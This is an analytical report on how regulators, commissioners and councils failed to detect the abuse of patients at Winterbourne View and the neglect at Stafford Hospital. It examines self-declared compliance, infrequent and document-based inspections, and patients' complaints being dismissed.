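# Why care inspections missed abuse at Winterbourne View and Mid Staffordshire

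## What happened at the two hospitals and who was meant to be checking

Patients at two English hospitals, Winterbourne View and Stafford Hospital, suffered serious mistreatment over several years while multiple public bodies shared responsibility for checking on their care. Winterbourne View was a small private hospital near Bristol for adults with learning disabilities (the British term for intellectual disabilities) and autism. Staff there assaulted and tormented patients until a television reporter filmed them in 2011. Stafford Hospital was a general hospital in the Midlands, part of the National Health Service (NHS). Between 2005 and 2009 its staff left many patients, often elderly, unwashed and without food or drink.

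Several kinds of organisation check hospitals in England. A national regulator assesses hospitals against set standards. NHS commissioners buy the care and are supposed to make sure it is safe. Local councils investigate safeguarding alerts, which are reports that an adult at risk may have been abused. All of these checks existed throughout both scandals. Official inquiries later examined the checkers' conduct almost as closely as the staff's, so the two cases are useful for understanding how checks fail.

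### Winterbourne View

Castlebeck, a care company based in Darlington, in north-east England, opened Winterbourne View in December 2006. *Winterbourne View Hospital* (Flynn, 2012), written for the local safeguarding board, reconstructs what followed. Flynn's inquiry had no legal power to make anyone cooperate. Castlebeck withheld some internal papers, and she could trace the histories of only 20 of the 51 former patients, so her account of daily life there is patchy outside the weeks the cameras covered.

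The hospital had 24 beds on two wards. Most patients were detained under the Mental Health Act 1983, which allows people to be held in hospital against their will. The stated purpose was to assess them, treat them and prepare them to leave. The average fee was £3,500 a week for each patient. Castlebeck declined to tell Flynn how much of that it spent on nursing, activities or food, citing commercial sensitivity. The staffing plan provided for 13 managers and nurses and 31 support workers, who needed no professional registration and earned around £16,000 a year. Almost 400 people held those 44 posts over four and a half years.

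Joe Casey, a reporter for the BBC's Panorama, took a job as a support worker at Winterbourne View and filmed in secret for five weeks, after a former senior nurse had warned the company and the regulator without result. Most of his footage came from the locked top-floor ward, where ten men and women spent much of the day in a lounge. He filmed staff pinning a patient called Simone under a chair, and on one day he saw them assault her at least five times. They put her under a cold shower in her clothes, and a nurse who watched part of this did nothing. Later a support worker doused her with water outdoors, when it was just above freezing, until she lay shivering on the ground. Another patient, Simon, was afraid of toilets, and a support worker who knew this crushed him against a toilet wall.

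One incident shows how a written record could make abuse look routine. A senior support worker decided that a woman was slow to get up and dragged her from her bed, with Casey helping. Within minutes the woman was in the corridor, naked and hysterical. The support worker then wrote that she had been reluctant to get up, that staff had offered her female support, and that she had become aggressive. Casey also thought the official count of 24 restraints in a single week was far too low, because staff usually did not record them.

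Panorama broadcast the film, *Undercover Care: The Abuse Exposed*, on 31 May 2011, by which time Castlebeck had suspended 13 staff. The hospital closed on 24 June. Nine support workers and two nurses later admitted 38 charges of neglect or ill-treatment of five patients, according to Channel 4 News' *Six carers jailed for Winterbourne View care home abuse*. Six went to prison and five received suspended sentences. The longest term, two years, went to Wayne Rogers, who had admitted nine counts, according to the social work magazine Community Care. The judge said the abuse would have continued if the BBC had not uncovered it, according to Learning Disability Today's *Winterbourne View abusers sentenced*. The prosecution did not rely on evidence from any former patient.

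### Stafford Hospital

The harm at Stafford was of a different kind. The hospital's operator was Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust. Trusts are public bodies that run one or more hospitals, and foundation trusts have more independence from central government. *Independent Inquiry into care provided by Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (Francis, 2010) gathered accounts from patients, relatives and staff for the years 2005 to 2009. Robert Francis, a barrister, heard 33 patients' cases in person, and 22 of them involved serious concerns about help with the toilet. Nurses left patients on commodes for far too long, or in sheets soiled with urine and faeces, and some families took the sheets home to wash. About half of those who gave evidence in person described problems with food and drink, such as meals that staff left out of reach and later took away untouched. One patient fell repeatedly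 while unsupervised and was fatally injured in the last fall.

These accounts are limited as evidence because people with a grievance had the most reason to come forward, and Francis did not test what they told him as a court would have. He also heard from a substantial minority who had only praise for the hospital. He still found the accounts convincing because so many of them matched and many of the witnesses had complained before the scandal reached the newspapers. He attributed the neglect to callous staff in only a few cases. More often, there were too few nurses on duty for wards full of frail and confused people.

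Relatives saw all of this at the bedside every day, and some formed a group, Cure the NHS, to press their complaints. The national regulator of the time, the Healthcare Commission (2009), began an investigation in the spring of 2008 because death rates among patients admitted as emergencies appeared to have been high since April 2005. The figures were contentious, and Francis treated their meaning as still open to debate. They were useful because they prompted the investigation. The investigators interviewed more than 300 people and found many problems that were clear without statistics. In March 2009 the Healthcare Commission (2009) announced that it had found deficiencies at "virtually every stage" of emergency care, including low staffing and inadequate nursing.

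Francis then chaired a second, larger inquiry into why nobody had discovered the problems sooner. In *Press Statement*, issued with the results on 6 February 2013, he thanked the patients and families whose efforts had brought the facts to light, and wrote that a "painstaking investigation by a team of skilled inspectors" had eventually exposed the truth. Both groups seem to deserve credit. The families knew about the problems but lacked the standing to make anyone act, and the inspectors who had that standing arrived years late.

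### Who was responsible for checking

The national regulator changed partway through the story of Winterbourne View and just as the Stafford findings came out.

| Body | Dates | Its job | Hospital concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare Commission | 2004 to end of March 2009 | Regulated NHS and private healthcare in England | Both |
| Mental Health Act Commission | Until the merger of April 2009 | Visited patients detained under mental health law | Winterbourne View |
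| Care Quality Commission (CQC) | From April 2009 | Took over from both commissions and also regulated adult social care | Both |
| Monitor | Throughout 2005–2009 | Decided whether NHS trusts were fit for foundation status | Stafford |
| South Gloucestershire Council's safeguarding team | First alert January 2008, closure June 2011 | Investigated reports of abuse of adults at risk | Winterbourne View |
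| NHS commissioners (primary care trusts) | Throughout, at both | Bought care for patients and had to arrange for it to be safe and effective | Both |

Regional bodies called strategic health authorities oversaw the primary care trusts and represented the Department of Health. The police and the tribunal that hears appeals against detention also had dealings with Winterbourne View.

Several bodies shared this oversight, and each was responsible for only a narrow part of it. Nine primary care trusts in England bought places at Winterbourne View for 48 patients, generally one at a time and on Castlebeck's own contract, and no single buyer took the lead. Flynn found that the trusts were mostly unaware of what was happening there. The council had to investigate alerts about patients it had not placed and did not pay for. Castlebeck could build the hospital without negotiating with the council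 or the regulator.

At Stafford, according to Francis, Monitor concentrated on finances and corporate governance and did not properly consider whether patients were safe. The primary care trusts lacked the tools to judge the quality of the care they were buying. The Healthcare Commission had to assess trusts against standards that did not adequately test the care patients received, and it relied heavily on trusts' own declarations. Francis also described how, throughout the system, each body assumed that another was doing the important work satisfactorily, an assumption that becomes easier to make as the number of bodies grows.

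The 2009 reorganisation made matters worse. The Healthcare Commission published its Stafford findings in its last month. Francis warned that nobody had dealt adequately with the loss of institutional memory in such reorganisations. Flynn criticised both the Healthcare Commission and the CQC for reports on Winterbourne View that took too little account of the hospital's history.

### Why the patients could not do the checking themselves

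Winterbourne View faced little of the pressure that most services face from customers who can go elsewhere. NHS organisations chose the hospital and paid for it, most patients could not lawfully leave, and families had no influence over the placement. The Department of Health's *Winterbourne View*, a summary of the government's review, reports that the average stay was 19 months and that almost half of the patients were more than 40 miles from their families or main carers. Visiting relatives sat with patients in a visitors' lounge and could not go up to the top-floor ward or into the bedrooms.

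Patients did speak up, but Flynn found that listeners dismissed what they said as unreliable and attributed it to mental incapacity, mental illness or a wish to get out. One patient, whom she calls Tom, entered the hospital for assessment after an overdose. When he tried to run away to his family, the hospital detained him for treatment. He told his family about abuse he had suffered and seen. They took it to the manager, who replied that Tom would say "anything" to go home.

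Tom's wish to leave could not show whether his complaint was true. As the manager's reply implied, a person held against his will has a motive to invent a complaint, but people whom staff are beating also want to go home, usually more than anyone else does. The sensible response would have been to look for evidence that did not depend on Tom's word, but his motive was treated as a reason to stop asking. Staff read patients' behaviour in the same circular way. When patients were angry, hurt themselves or ran away, staff took it as proof that they needed to be in hospital, and rarely asked whether the patients were reacting to what went on there.

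Even Simone's parents did not believe her when she told them that staff had hit her, kicked her and pulled her hair. They could not believe that staff would be so cruel, and they were distressed when they learned the truth. The hospital controlled patients' access to advocates, who speak independently on a patient's behalf, and Flynn found no sign that anyone had dealt with the patients' written complaints. She also found cases in which patients and their families were threatened with the improper use of mental health law.

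At Stafford the obstacles were different. Many patients were confused or close to death, and some died while receiving the poor care they might have complained about. Their relatives could see what was wrong, and some feared that nobody else would wash a patient if they stopped doing it themselves. But they had nobody who would treat their complaints as information about the hospital. Francis found that people complained and that often nothing effective was done in response.

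### Look, see, recognise, act

A check on care has to get through four steps before it protects anyone, and these cases broke down at different ones.

Somebody from outside has to check care by visiting the place where it happens or getting direct evidence from it. Commissioners who bought a bed from a distance and never pressed the hospital to explain how it spent the money had barely begun to do this.

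The person checking also has to see the care as it is on an ordinary day. Families who visited Winterbourne View could not, because they saw only a lounge.

The person then has to recognise that the information points to abuse or poor care. Simone's parents had an accurate description of the abuse but could not believe it. The strategic health authority responsible for Stafford knew of the concerns about high death rates but, according to Francis, preferred to explain them away.

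Finally, somebody has to *act* in a way that changes what happens to the patient. The nurse who stood by during Simone's cold shower didn't need an inspector to tell him it was abuse, and Stafford's relatives had already been through the first three steps many times.

If a check has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the four steps, and the steps are independent, it completes all four only about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Making one step perfect raises that to 51%, which is one reason a single reform, such as more visits, may achieve less than its supporters expect. The Panorama team completed all four steps. Casey went in as an employee, the staff behaved as usual in front of him, the programme's makers showed the footage to specialists in the care of such patients, and the BBC wrote to Castlebeck with its allegations. South Gloucestershire Council received a copy of that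 letter on 12 May 2011 and held an urgent safeguarding meeting the next day.

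## Checking by paperwork: how providers' own declarations replaced visits

The Healthcare Commission did most of its routine checking on paper. Hospitals declared that they met the required standards, and officials compared the declarations with their other information, then inspected only a minority of hospitals. Winterbourne View was private and Stafford was an NHS hospital, so they came under different versions of this system.

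### One inspection in five years

Private hospitals came under the Care Standards Act 2000. According to Flynn, the Commission had to inspect them only once every five years, and to visit only if it lacked enough evidence that a hospital was performing as required. It chose a tenth of each year's inspections at random. Otherwise it relied on an annual desk assessment, in which each provider set out how it complied with the regulations and officials decided whether a visit was needed.

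Winterbourne View sent in its first self-assessment in June 2007, about six months after it opened. The Commission concluded that the hospital needed no inspection under the Act for 2007–08. In 2007 the Mental Health Act Commission, which visited detained patients, had raised concerns about restraint and access to advocates at the hospital, but the two commissions exchanged no information about it.

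The second self-assessment, in September 2008, did disclose the important fact that the hospital had no registered manager, the person who answers to the regulator for how a service is run. A provider would struggle to hide a fact like this on a form, but a form is much less likely to reveal how staff treat patients on a locked ward, especially if the managers who fill it in don't know or would rather not know.

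Winterbourne View was open for only about four and a half years, so it could have failed and closed before the five-year rule required an inspection. Inspectors did go there for other reasons, but the rule allowed new hospitals the longest period without scrutiny when the regulator knew least about them.

### The annual health check

The Healthcare Commission had a statutory duty to assess NHS organisations and give them annual ratings, as its *Investigation into Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust* (2009) explains. From 2005/06 it did this through a four-stage process called the annual health check, which officials who had run it later described to Francis's second inquiry.

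1. The board of each trust declared whether the trust complied with each of the government's core standards. The board could answer only "compliance" or "non-compliance". It also had to publish, unedited, the comments of local bodies such as commissioners and council scrutiny committees. It kept its evidence at the trust in case inspectors asked for it.
2. The Commission compared the declarations with its own data, which for 2006/07 came to 1,267 items from more than 60 sources, including surveys of patients and staff. Statisticians then estimated how likely each trust was to have declared compliance wrongly.
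3. The Commission picked the tenth of trusts with the highest estimated risk for a visit, and another tenth at random.
4. Assessors checked five core standards at each of these trusts, usually the ones they thought most doubtful. They could widen the check if they found a problem, and a trust that had declared wrongly lost marks.

In the NHS, assessors could make a visit without looking at a ward. Robert Cleary, who headed this work at the Commission, gave the example of a standard on staff training. Assessors would expect to see a training programme and a list of those who attended. They would ask how managers knew the training was good enough, but would not talk to the nurses who had taken it.

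The wording of the standards encouraged this. Many of them required a trust to have "systems in place" to achieve something. Ian Kennedy, who chaired the Commission, objected before the government published them in 2004, writing that trusts should have to reduce the risk of infection, for example, not merely have systems for reducing it. Lord Warner, the health minister responsible, thought some attention to process was inevitable, since "you cannot have good outcomes without good process". That is often true, but a standard about process tests whether the process exists, and a trust can have one that does not work.

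Kennedy lost most of that argument. The Department of Health also kept a sentence promising that the core standards would assure the public that services were safe, although he had asked the department to delete it because "aberrant but as yet undetected behaviour may be taking place".

A board could truthfully declare compliance while patients lay in dirty beds. In 2005/06 only 22 of 570 trusts declared that they failed a standard on giving patients suitable information about how to complain. Marcia Fry, a senior Commission official, believed that many of the others knew they were poor at this but declared compliance because the question literally asked only whether they had a system.

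### What Mid Staffordshire declared

The trust that ran Stafford Hospital had an erratic record even before the health check. It once held three stars, the top mark under an older rating system, despite a highly critical review by the previous regulator in 2002. In 2004 the Healthcare Commission cut it to no stars, apparently because it had failed to submit the required data. Neither rating reliably reflected how staff treated patients.

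In October 2006 the Commission published its first health check results and rated the trust "fair" for both quality of services and use of resources. Shelagh Hawkins, the Commission's regional assessor, had already noted in July that an external audit, described as "damning", contradicted what the trust had declared about managing clinical risk. She was reassured because the trust had commissioned the audit itself and seemed to be acting on it.

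The next declaration, in April 2007, reported much better compliance. The board said it had reasonable assurance that the trust met 41 of the 44 core standards. The three exceptions were mandatory training, patients' consent and planning for major emergencies. A month earlier the board had changed its answer from non-compliant to compliant on another standard, which covered whether clinicians kept their skills up to date. The Commission's area manager later agreed that the minutes did not make clear why.

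The declaration on hygiene shows how the regulator could end up relying on its own earlier assurance. In January 2007 two Commission officials went to the trust to try out a new method of checking infection control. They read documents and asked managers about their plans, but did not inspect any wards. Afterwards a colleague wrote to the chief executive that she was "reassured and indeed impressed". In April the trust quoted this letter as evidence that it met the core standard. The county council's health scrutiny committee had concerns about cleanliness, but it too had found the apparently positive result reassuring. In July, assessors from the Commission came to check the declaration and accepted the Commission's own visit and letter among the evidence that the wards were clean.

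The Commission's data were less favourable. In the cross-check of the 2007 declaration, the trust was similar to expected on 903 indicators, better on 61 and worse on 77. The 77 included patients' answers to a national survey, in which unusually high proportions said that their ward was dirty and that doctors and nurses did not wash their hands between patients. They also included death rates for several groups of illnesses, but these rates counted for less because they came from the previous year.

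Even so, this was enough to put Mid Staffordshire in the riskiest tenth of trusts. On 18 July 2007 the Commission sent two assessors from outside the area. They again inspected no wards, and they found the trust compliant on all five standards they checked. They relied on about 24 documents, such as cleaning schedules, policies and an audit, as evidence that the wards were clean. They counted visits by a forum of local patients in the trust's favour, but their report did not mention the forum's finding that the emergency assessment unit fell short of the proper standards "all too frequently".

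Heather Wood, who led the Commission's later investigation of the trust, concluded that it had been "in chaos" at the time of this assessment. She did not blame the assessors, because she thought they had no real freedom to question a trust further if it could supply the right documents.

The trust's paper record kept improving during Wood's investigation. In October 2008 she wrote to two colleagues that the Commission's assessment gave the trust nine out of nine for standards of care, although its patients died at very high rates after emergency admission and had given it appalling survey results. One of them, the Commission's national clinical adviser, replied that the health check was on the whole "meaningless to clinicians". Anna Walker, the Commission's chief executive, later said she struggled to understand how the trust's board had judged itself compliant in its 2007/08 declaration.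 Even after the Commission published its damning findings in March 2009, the trust kept a high mark for privacy and dignity because it had a policy and somebody responsible for it.

The Healthcare Commission meant these ratings for the public as well as for managers. Its *Annual report and accounts 2006/2007* listed among the year's achievements publishing its assessments in a form accessible to patients for the first time. Wood objected that patients would take "quality of care" to mean what happened to people in hospital. She thought something like "organisational arrangements" would have been a better name for what the Commission had measured.

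### The case for checking this way

The people who designed the Commission's health check had serious reasons for it. The previous regulator had inspected hospitals more intensively, and according to the chief medical officer at the time, the government abolished it largely because NHS chief executives complained that inspections left them little time for anything else. Preparing for an inspection takes managers away from running the hospital, and in a good hospital patients may lose more from that distraction than they gain from the inspection.

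Philip Hampton's review of inspection and enforcement for the Treasury, published in March 2005, argued that regulators in general should concentrate on the organisations that posed the greatest risk and inspect the rest only when they had a reason to. The review became the main authority for "light touch" regulation, and the Commission's officials cited it as one reason for their selective approach.

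The scale of the job was another reason for relying on declarations. The Commission had about 40 standards to check at 400 to 500 organisations, which made some 20,000 possible breaches a year. It could have inspected them all only superficially. It seems reasonable to send fewer assessors for longer to the places most likely to have problems. The random visits and the penalty for wrong declarations gave the other trusts a reason to be honest.

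Making a board answer for its own hospital also had some merit. Una O'Brien, a manager at a large London trust who later ran the Department of Health, recalled her board demanding a rigorous justification for each statement in its first declaration. In a survey of 220 trusts, 93% said the health check had a positive effect on patient care, and 70% thought the declaration a good use of staff time. But these were the views of the organisations being assessed, which usually passed the check and so had little reason to resent it.

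The best evidence for the system is that the statistics used to target visits helped the Commission, to some extent, to find inaccurate declarations. In 2006/07 assessors visited 85 trusts and found fault with the declarations of 17, only four of which had been chosen at random. If half the visits were random, as the design intended, about 31% of the targeted trusts had declared wrongly, compared with about 9% of those chosen at random.

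### Where it broke down

If 9% of randomly chosen trusts had made wrong declarations, then so had roughly 45 of the 480 or so trusts that nobody visited, and the system missed them. The real number was probably higher, because assessors who mainly read documents would catch only the declarations that the trust's own documents failed to support.

Trusts also had little incentive to answer honestly. A trust whose data raised no alarm had a one in ten chance of a visit, and assessors then checked only five of the 44 standards. If they had picked those five at random, a false answer would have had about a 1% chance of being checked. They chose standards that looked doubtful, so the chance was higher, but a board tempted to overstate its compliance still had little to fear. Wood believed that senior managers gave clear-cut answers to avoid further scrutiny, and she concluded that self-assessment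 was not a realistic basis for regulation.

Selecting by risk depends on where the information about risk comes from, and at Winterbourne View the Commission based its decision on the provider's self-assessment. A company that knows it runs a hospital badly has the strongest motive to write a reassuring form, and one that doesn't know will write one in good faith. Either way, the regulator classes a hospital that most needs inspecting as low risk and goes elsewhere. Hampton's principle works only if the regulator can tell good providers from bad ones before it inspects, and for a hospital largely closed to outsiders, inspection may be the only way to find out.

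Inspection failed differently at Stafford than at Winterbourne View. The Commission had information that the trust had not written, including patients' survey responses, and this correctly led it to select the hospital for a visit. But the assessors then let the trust's own documents settle the doubts that this information had raised.

Because the checks relied on paperwork, a provider could also fail a standard it had met. The local primary care trust, which ran services as well as buying them, failed certain standards over a different hospital because it couldn't produce the right documents. It had already taken the Commission's representatives to the hospital to show them that it had been rebuilt to meet the standard. The trust was rated "weak" for quality in 2007, the year Mid Staffordshire passed.

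Francis's second inquiry, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), found a general tendency to give good news about a service more weight than information that implied a problem. The tendency affected the trust as well as its regulators. A later volume of the inquiry's report lists "reliance on external assessments" among the features of the trust's culture. The board was reassured by assessments based on evidence it had supplied itself.

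### Which paper the inspectors read

Documents can still be useful to an inspector. Winterbourne View's files contained a good deal of evidence of what was wrong, mostly in the care records, which staff write as events happen. Very little of it was in the documents Castlebeck had written to describe how the hospital was supposed to work.

Castlebeck's policies looked impressive. The company had a Quality Manual, and the hospital promised in its statement of purpose that staff had specific training in the law and in protecting the rights of detained patients. In May and June 2011, CQC inspectors went through the hospital's records. Flynn reports that they found staff had not followed the manual's processes and the training records did not match the statement of purpose. The hospital had recorded that all staff were to have first aid training, but only nine of 53 had received it.

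The daily care records were worse, with staff describing patients in disrespectful language and some records giving inconsistent accounts of the events around a restraint. The inspectors concluded that staff had not always used restraint appropriately or as a last resort, and that the hospital was failing ten essential standards overall. Flynn's chronology shows that records from 2009 already contained evidence that harmful restraint was continuing.

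Complaints are the clearest example. The inspectors asked for copies of any the hospital had received, and staff told them there had been none since 2009. But there were complaints in patients' care notes and in the minutes of the hospital's clinical governance committee, which was supposed to oversee the quality of care. Nobody had investigated them.

The answer the inspectors received may not have been a deliberate lie. A hospital has "received a complaint" only if someone on the staff decides that what a patient said was a complaint and records it as one. When staff regarded patients' accusations as symptoms, or as attempts to get out, they recorded them in the notes as descriptions of the patient's behaviour. The complaints file was therefore a kind of declaration, because staff had already decided what went into it. An inspector who read the notes would have found at least some of what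 patients had actually said. An inspector might also have wondered why a hospital full of people held against their will, some of whom kept running away, had gone more than a year without a complaint.

There are two reasons not to make too much of this. The inspectors of 2011 knew about the BBC's allegations before they arrived, and it's easier to see a pattern in notes when you already know what to look for. Care records can also be false, as was the entry about the woman a support worker dragged from her bed.

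Still, a false care record is harder to maintain than a good policy. A company writes a policy once, often with the regulator in mind, and the text stays the same whatever happens on the ward. Dozens of people write the care records over hundreds of shifts, mostly without thinking about inspectors. These records contradict each other, and sometimes contradict records that the hospital doesn't control. After one patient harmed himself, the hospital's incident form recorded staples to the wound, while the accident and emergency notes recorded that he needed no sutures. Either record might be wrong, but an inspector who had both would know to ask about the difference.

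It also matters who chooses the records. The Commission sometimes asked NHS trusts for more than a policy, expecting them to show real examples of problems passing through their systems for overseeing care. Cleary acknowledged that a board could pick the few cases in which the system had worked, and that assessors could not tell these were unrepresentative unless somebody outside the trust told them. Inspectors who accept a hospital's selection of its records are in effect accepting its declaration. To learn much from the notes, they have to pick the patients and the weeks themselves.

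## What inspectors saw when they did visit

Regulators' staff visited Winterbourne View at least seven times between October 2007 and September 2010. Some asked repeatedly about restraint, and they found many problems, but they did not uncover the assaults. Flynn compiled the dates from several organisations' records and warns that her chronology is incomplete.

Some of the visitors were Mental Health Act Commissioners, who came on behalf of the detained patients. The others were inspectors, who checked the hospital against the national standards for private hospitals.

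| Date | Who came | Notice | What they found |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2007 | Mental Health Act Commission | Not recorded | Concerns about restraint, advocacy and patients' access to their bedrooms |
| March 2008 | Mental Health Act Commission | Not recorded | Most of the earlier recommendations still outstanding |
| 1 December 2008 | Healthcare Commission | None | 2 of 14 standards met, 2 almost met, 10 not met |
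| 24 March 2009 | Healthcare Commission | None | Six standards still not met |
| 18 June 2009 | Mental Health Act Commissioners, by then part of the CQC | Not recorded | No findings recorded for the day; a favourable annual statement in October |
| 15 December 2009 | CQC | Announced | 18 of 23 standards met, 5 almost met |
| 25 September 2010 | Mental Health Act Commissioner | Not recorded | Concerns about the hospital's inquiry into a patient's injury |

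### What the visits led to

The Mental Health Act Commission raised the right issue, restraint, from the start. After its October 2007 visit, it recommended that the hospital audit its use of restraint and update its policy, and the hospital wrote an action plan in reply. When a Commissioner returned in March, the hospital had dealt with some of the recommendations but not most of them, and the Commissioner found no audit and no new policy. In its report, the Commission called this a disappointment and urged the hospital to review its practice as soon as it could. According to Flynn, Castlebeck did not respond to the evidence of harmful restraint that a Commissioner had raised with it.

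Patients had also complained to the Commission that staff limited their access to their own bedrooms. The explanation was that all Castlebeck hospitals had a policy of preventing theft from rooms during daytime activities. As a result, patients had to spend the day where staff could see them and found it hard to get away from staff. In September 2010, almost three years after that first visit, a new patient complained that he was not allowed into his room to calm down.

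The Healthcare Commission's inspectors arrived without notice in December 2008. They concentrated on staff training, record keeping and information for patients, and checked only 14 of a possible 73 standards. The hospital failed ten of the 14, but the Commission used its legal powers only for the building, where damage had created electrical and fire hazards. It issued two statutory notices requiring the hospital to fix the problems immediately. Flynn's list of the failed standards includes controlled drugs, suicide prevention and patients' quality of life, but not restraint.

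The hospital sent in a detailed action plan in January, and the inspectors came back one evening in March 2009 to see what it had done. They could not check everything, because two patients had made unplanned trips to hospital that day. They found the hospital still failing on drugs, suicide prevention, records, complaints information, resuscitation and quality of life. A week later the CQC took over, and for its first 18 months it had to keep using the old standards and methods.

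Castlebeck reviewed its plan in July. It said the team was working hard to make the environment safe and "homely", starting by redecorating all the patient areas and refurbishing the lounges. It also decided to make the top floor an acute admissions ward, where Casey later filmed most of the abuse.

At an announced inspection in December 2009, CQC inspectors recorded that Castlebeck had fixed the problems with the building, which were the easiest to put right. Winterbourne View did not fail any of the 23 standards they checked. The inspectors asked for better control of medicines, warning notices where gas cylinders were stored, clear records of staff training and accurate information for patients about complaints.

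Patients were still coming to harm between the inspections of March and December 2009. In July staff restrained a woman for four and a half hours, five days after she arrived. In August and October two patients lost or damaged teeth in struggles with staff, and a police officer wrote to the managers that both appeared to have been punched in the face. The hospital's results may have improved because of the repairs, the advance notice or the different selection of standards, none of which required staff to treat patients any better. The figures alone cannot separate the effects of these changes.

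The CQC's annual statement on detained patients, published in the same month as the police officer's letter, was even more favourable. Staff were "visible and attentive", the staffing ratio was good, and patients who met Commissioners in a group and in private praised their care. The CQC was particularly pleased that the board took Commissioners' concerns seriously and put clear action plans in place at once. Eighteen months earlier, a Commissioner had found that the hospital had not carried out most of an action plan. A new support worker said she was left alone with ten patients one day that October while her colleagues dealt with an incident.

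The Healthcare Commission's report gave the hospital's building date as 1996, ten years too early. The CQC's next report repeated the mistake, which suggests that the inspectors who visited in 2009 had read the earlier report.

### The broken wrist

The September 2010 visit came closest to finding the abuse. The Commissioner met a patient with an arm in plaster, who said the wrist had broken during a restraint in July. The hospital had told the CQC that the patient had twisted and fractured the wrist while struggling on the floor and trying to attack staff. The Commissioner was unhappy with the hospital's investigation and unhappy that nobody had offered the patient legal or advocacy advice, and asked for more information.

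Flynn links the injury to a letter that a patient had written to the manager and deputy manager in July. The patient said staff had restrained her for trying to run away, and that one of them had slapped her face, bent her bad wrist and slammed her other wrist into the floor. "I heard it click," she wrote. Flynn does not record whether the Commissioner saw this letter. The acting manager and his deputy, who had received it, wrote the hospital's own analysis of the incident. CQC inspectors later found that the two had not acknowledged the conflicting accounts.

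The Commissioner knew that a restraint had injured a patient, and the investigation did not look right. Interviewing the staff separately and asking for every document from that week might have revealed a good deal more. The abuse was still going on when Casey started work on the ward less than five months later.

### Why the visitors missed the violence

One reason inspections missed abuse is that, as in the NHS, a document or a procedure was often enough to meet a standard. The harm at Winterbourne View came largely through restraint, which was also what the hospital trained its staff in most. Castlebeck gave Flynn the training histories of 25 employees, and all but one had taken a three-day course in managing conflict and restraining people safely. A clear record of this training could have satisfied an inspector. Castlebeck later acknowledged that staff did not restrain patients in the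 way the course had taught them.

The record also left out staff concerns about training, which would have been more useful to an inspector than a list of courses. In April 2009 a support worker wrote in an appraisal that they did not understand many things about when company policies applied. Nobody appears to have responded. That autumn a new employee complained that she had worked on the ward without taking the restraint course, and the company replied the following January that much of its training was "on the job and as incidents occur".

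Inspectors also spent very little time at the hospital, which ran day and night. They visited seven times in three years. The abuse was not especially rare, and even the official count of 24 restraints in one week works out at about one every four hours, if all of them took place in the 14 or so hours a day when patients were awake. An inspector who stayed for an afternoon would have had a fair chance of being in the building during one. The rate may have been lower in earlier years, and staff may have held back when a visitor was there. Still, Flynn does not mention any regulator watching a restraint, which was what inspectors most needed to see.

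What visitors heard from patients depended on what patients thought would happen afterwards. In March 2008 the Commissioner spoke to three of the 15 detained patients. Talking in private protects a patient from being overheard, but the visitor leaves at the end of the day and the patient stays with the staff. At Winterbourne View staff had a lot of power over what happened next:

- In 2008 a patient alleged that staff were threatening to detain the patient for treatment again under the Mental Health Act.
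- In 2010 the council received an alert that included threats to cancel a patient's home visit as a punishment.
- Staff rewarded patients who looked, talked and did their "best", and one patient missed out for being rude to others.
- The nursing notes of one new patient told staff to keep a record of all conversations, including telephone calls, and gave no reason.

Patients might reasonably have expected a complaint about staff to be treated as rudeness. In July 2010 two patients went with staff to a forum for people who used such services, where one patient said that a support worker had told her to spit at another member of staff. She had kept quiet because she didn't want to get anyone into trouble. The staff with her wrote that they told the patients that enough had been said and changed the subject.

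Patients were not always too frightened to complain. In September 2009, seven of them signed a letter complaining that a nurse kept promising them shopping trips that did not happen. A month later, the CQC reported that patients were complimentary. If visitors had known about the letter, they could have seen that patients were willing to criticise the hospital, and might have asked them about other things.

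### Families and advocates

Relatives and advocates could have told inspectors what patients would not. The hospital limited what both of them could find out.

At first some families could go to their relatives' bedrooms. One couple remembered staff saying they could visit at any time, but later they had to give notice. Another family said that the hospital made its reception room more comfortable, then stopped letting them go up to their son's room without giving a reason. "I think they had something to hide," one of them told Flynn's inquiry. A different family wondered why they could not go upstairs, but felt reassured because it was "a nice place downstairs".

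The restriction applied to professionals too. When staff from a patient's next home came to assess him, the acting manager told them they could not go to his ward because visits upset the other patients. Before another man's admission, the manager would not show his family the top floor, although they, his care manager and staff who worked with him were all concerned about his going there.

Relatives were much less useful as witnesses because the hospital had closed its wards to visitors. An inspector who asked them about the hospital would have heard an accurate account of a clean building and a pleasant lounge. It would have been better to ask when they had last seen the patient's bedroom. If several families had given the same answer, the inspector would have learned that the wards were closed to visitors, even if no one alleged abuse.

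The Mental Health Act Commission reported in 2008 that some of the NHS bodies buying places paid for advocacy but most did not, and that patients without this funding had to pay for it themselves. Flynn found that even when advocacy was funded, the hospital controlled which patients could see an advocate. Providers should not make this decision, because a service that harms its patients has an interest in keeping them away from someone whose job is to take their side.

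There is some evidence that easier access to advocates would have mattered. In March 2010 a patient told an advocate that a member of staff had squeezed his neck during a restraint. The hospital reported this to the CQC, and the police interviewed people and then advised the hospital to investigate internally. In September another patient told an advocate that staff were winding him up and that he had to tell them everything he was doing, even going to the toilet. The note of that conversation ends with "staff to be informed". These are only two conversations, but in both the patient complained about staff, while the Commissioners who spoke to patients the previous year had heard compliments.

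### What outsiders working there noticed

Workers from another care company, European Lifestyles, did see staff mistreating patients in 2009, while they were at Winterbourne View to support a patient who was about to move to one of the company's services. They raised concerns about the hospital in June, the same month that Mental Health Act Commissioners visited. On 14 September one of them saw an inappropriate restraint, and on 25 September one saw a member of staff pull a patient's hair after the patient grabbed them.

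These workers were not investigators and could not demand documents, but they worked alongside the hospital's staff and knew something about caring for people with learning disabilities. Staff from Rose Villa, a nearby Castlebeck unit to which some patients had moved, also noticed inappropriate behaviour and complained. Both groups, like Casey later, saw the hospital's daily work more closely than an official with a list of standards did.

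The regulations also required Castlebeck to send a director or another suitable person every six months to visit without notice and interview patients and their representatives. The company's report to the Healthcare Commission on its March 2009 visit reflected staff's worries about being vulnerable to allegations. Patients had contributed very little to it, and the CQC later noted that nobody had treated this as a cause for concern.

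### After the BBC's warning

On the day of the Panorama broadcast, the CQC (2011) announced that it had made three unannounced visits to the hospital and apologised for not acting sooner. Its regional director, Ian Biggs, acknowledged on the programme that inspectors had visited three times in the previous two years and found no evidence of abuse. He disagreed that the regulatory system had failed, saying that the CQC was only one part of the system for protecting adults.

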